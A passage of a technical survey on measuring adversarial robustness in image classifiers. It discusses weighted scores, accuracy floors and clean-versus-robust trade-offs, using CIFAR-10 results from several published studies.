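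However, the attacked share π is the fraction of inputs that an adversary attacks, while the tolerance ρ is the fraction of perturbations of a single input that may cause a mistake. If ρ is 1%, an adversary who can search will look for that 1%. A high score on this measure is therefore evidence of robustness to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but only weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

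In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with training designed for random perturbations, across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually gave better protection against both random perturbations and deliberate attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy. The other methods kept clean accuracy high but protected less well against attacks.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) starts from adversarial examples but gives less weight to those with the highest loss. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%. The aim is again to withstand a larger share of random perturbations, so this method also gives up some focus on the worst case.

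The share of unaltered images in training is a simpler setting, but it doesn't work like the weight in a score. Hou and Liu raised that share from 20% to 33% for their threat-conditional networks on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18, accuracy rose on both clean images (92.08% to 92.77%) and images attacked at 8/255 (43.45% to 44.85%). For a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. So if a user expects 10% of inputs to be attacks, training on 10% attacked images won't necessarily give the best network.

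### Setting a floor

A user who can't estimate π or the costs may still know what level of accuracy is unacceptable. They can set a minimum for either clean or robust accuracy and, among the classifiers that meet it, pick the one that does best on the other. In the TRADES sweep, a user who requires at least 85% clean accuracy would pick the network at 1/λ = 2, which has 85.22% clean and 48.22% robust accuracy. A user who requires at least 87% would pick the one at 1/λ = 1, which has 87.01% clean and 44.68% robust accuracy.

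With an 87% floor, clean accuracy above 87% doesn't count in a network's favor, and a network just below 87% is rejected. A network with 86.9% clean and 60% robust accuracy would fail, although almost anyone would prefer it to the one selected. The selected network passes by only 0.01 points, far less than the standard error of about 0.34 points for an accuracy near 87% measured on 10,000 test images.

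Bunzel comes close to proposing a floor on clean accuracy, noting that a business might accept a two-point loss as insurance, while a ten-point loss might make the model unusable. A strict two-point limit would rule out every robust model in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, where the smallest loss relative to the best undefended model is 4.27 points. For the 41 robust models that can be compared with an undefended model of exactly the same architecture, the smallest loss is 2.18 points.

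### What a weighted sum can never select

Suppose the available classifiers have these clean and robust accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B | 88% | 30% |
| C | 85% | 57% |

A, B and C are all on the trade-off frontier, since none is beaten on both accuracies. But no weighted mean ranks B first, because B beats A only if the weight on robust accuracy is above 18.9% and beats C only if it is below 10%. A ranks first up to a weight of 14.9%, and C ranks first beyond that.

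On a plot of the two accuracies, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through 39.9% robust accuracy at 88% clean accuracy, almost ten points above B. A weighted mean cannot select B, because it can select only classifiers that no line between two others passes above. A floor on clean accuracy can select B. If the user needs at least 86% clean accuracy, C fails and B is more robust than A.

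This isn't always a defect of the weighted mean. A user could run C on a random 70% of inputs and A on the rest, which gives 88% clean accuracy and an expected robust accuracy of at least 39.9%. That is better than B, provided the attacker gets only one try per input and can't predict which classifier will answer. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, A will eventually classify it, so B may be the better choice.

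Samsinger and colleagues found a real example in published results for a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each batch of images m times. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network has the highest expected accuracy if fewer than about 10% of inputs are attacked. The network with m = 2 is best between about 10% and 30%, and the one with m = 8 is best above that. The networks with m = 4 and m = 10 are never best. They recommend plotting each network's expected accuracy against π, the share of inputs attacked, which gives a straight line from its clean accuracy at π = 0 to its robust accuracy at π = 1. Users who are unsure of π can then see the range over which each network is best.

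### Whether to combine the accuracies at all

The case for a single score is mainly practical. Li and colleagues find it awkward to compare defences by two accuracies and want to judge them all by one principle. Choosing automatically between versions of a network also requires some rule for combining the two accuracies. Zhao and colleagues, for example, save a network at many points during training and report the version with the highest Weighted Robust Accuracy.

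Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, want to keep robustness separate from accuracy. They define it as prediction stability, so a constant classifier always gets the highest robustness score. They show that if a classifier has accuracy α, and random perturbations change its prediction in a share δ of cases and the true label in a share η, then its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least α − δ − η. For example, 95% accuracy with δ at 10% and η at 1% guarantees 84%. Someone who knows the separate quantities can therefore put a lower bound on overall performance and also see whether mistakes or instability are the main problem.

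Bunzel accepts robust accuracy as a measure but refuses to combine it with the loss of clean accuracy, arguing that any single number hides information. VanillaBench reports the two accuracies separately, alongside an undefended reference. This lets users with different attack rates and costs apply their own weights, which a published score alone does not, though it doesn't tell them which model to deploy. Robust accuracy is also itself a summary that depends on a norm, a budget and an attack.

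Two networks tested by Zhao and colleagues have the same Weighted Robust Accuracy, 66.84%, but different clean and robust accuracies. A MobileNet-v2 trained with B-MTARD has 89.09% clean accuracy and 44.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with the squared-error loss of Pang and colleagues has 84.43% and 49.25%. If 10% of inputs are attacks, the MobileNet's expected accuracy is 84.6% and the ResNet's is 80.9%. If 90% are attacks, the ResNet is ahead by about the same margin, 52.8% to 49.0%.
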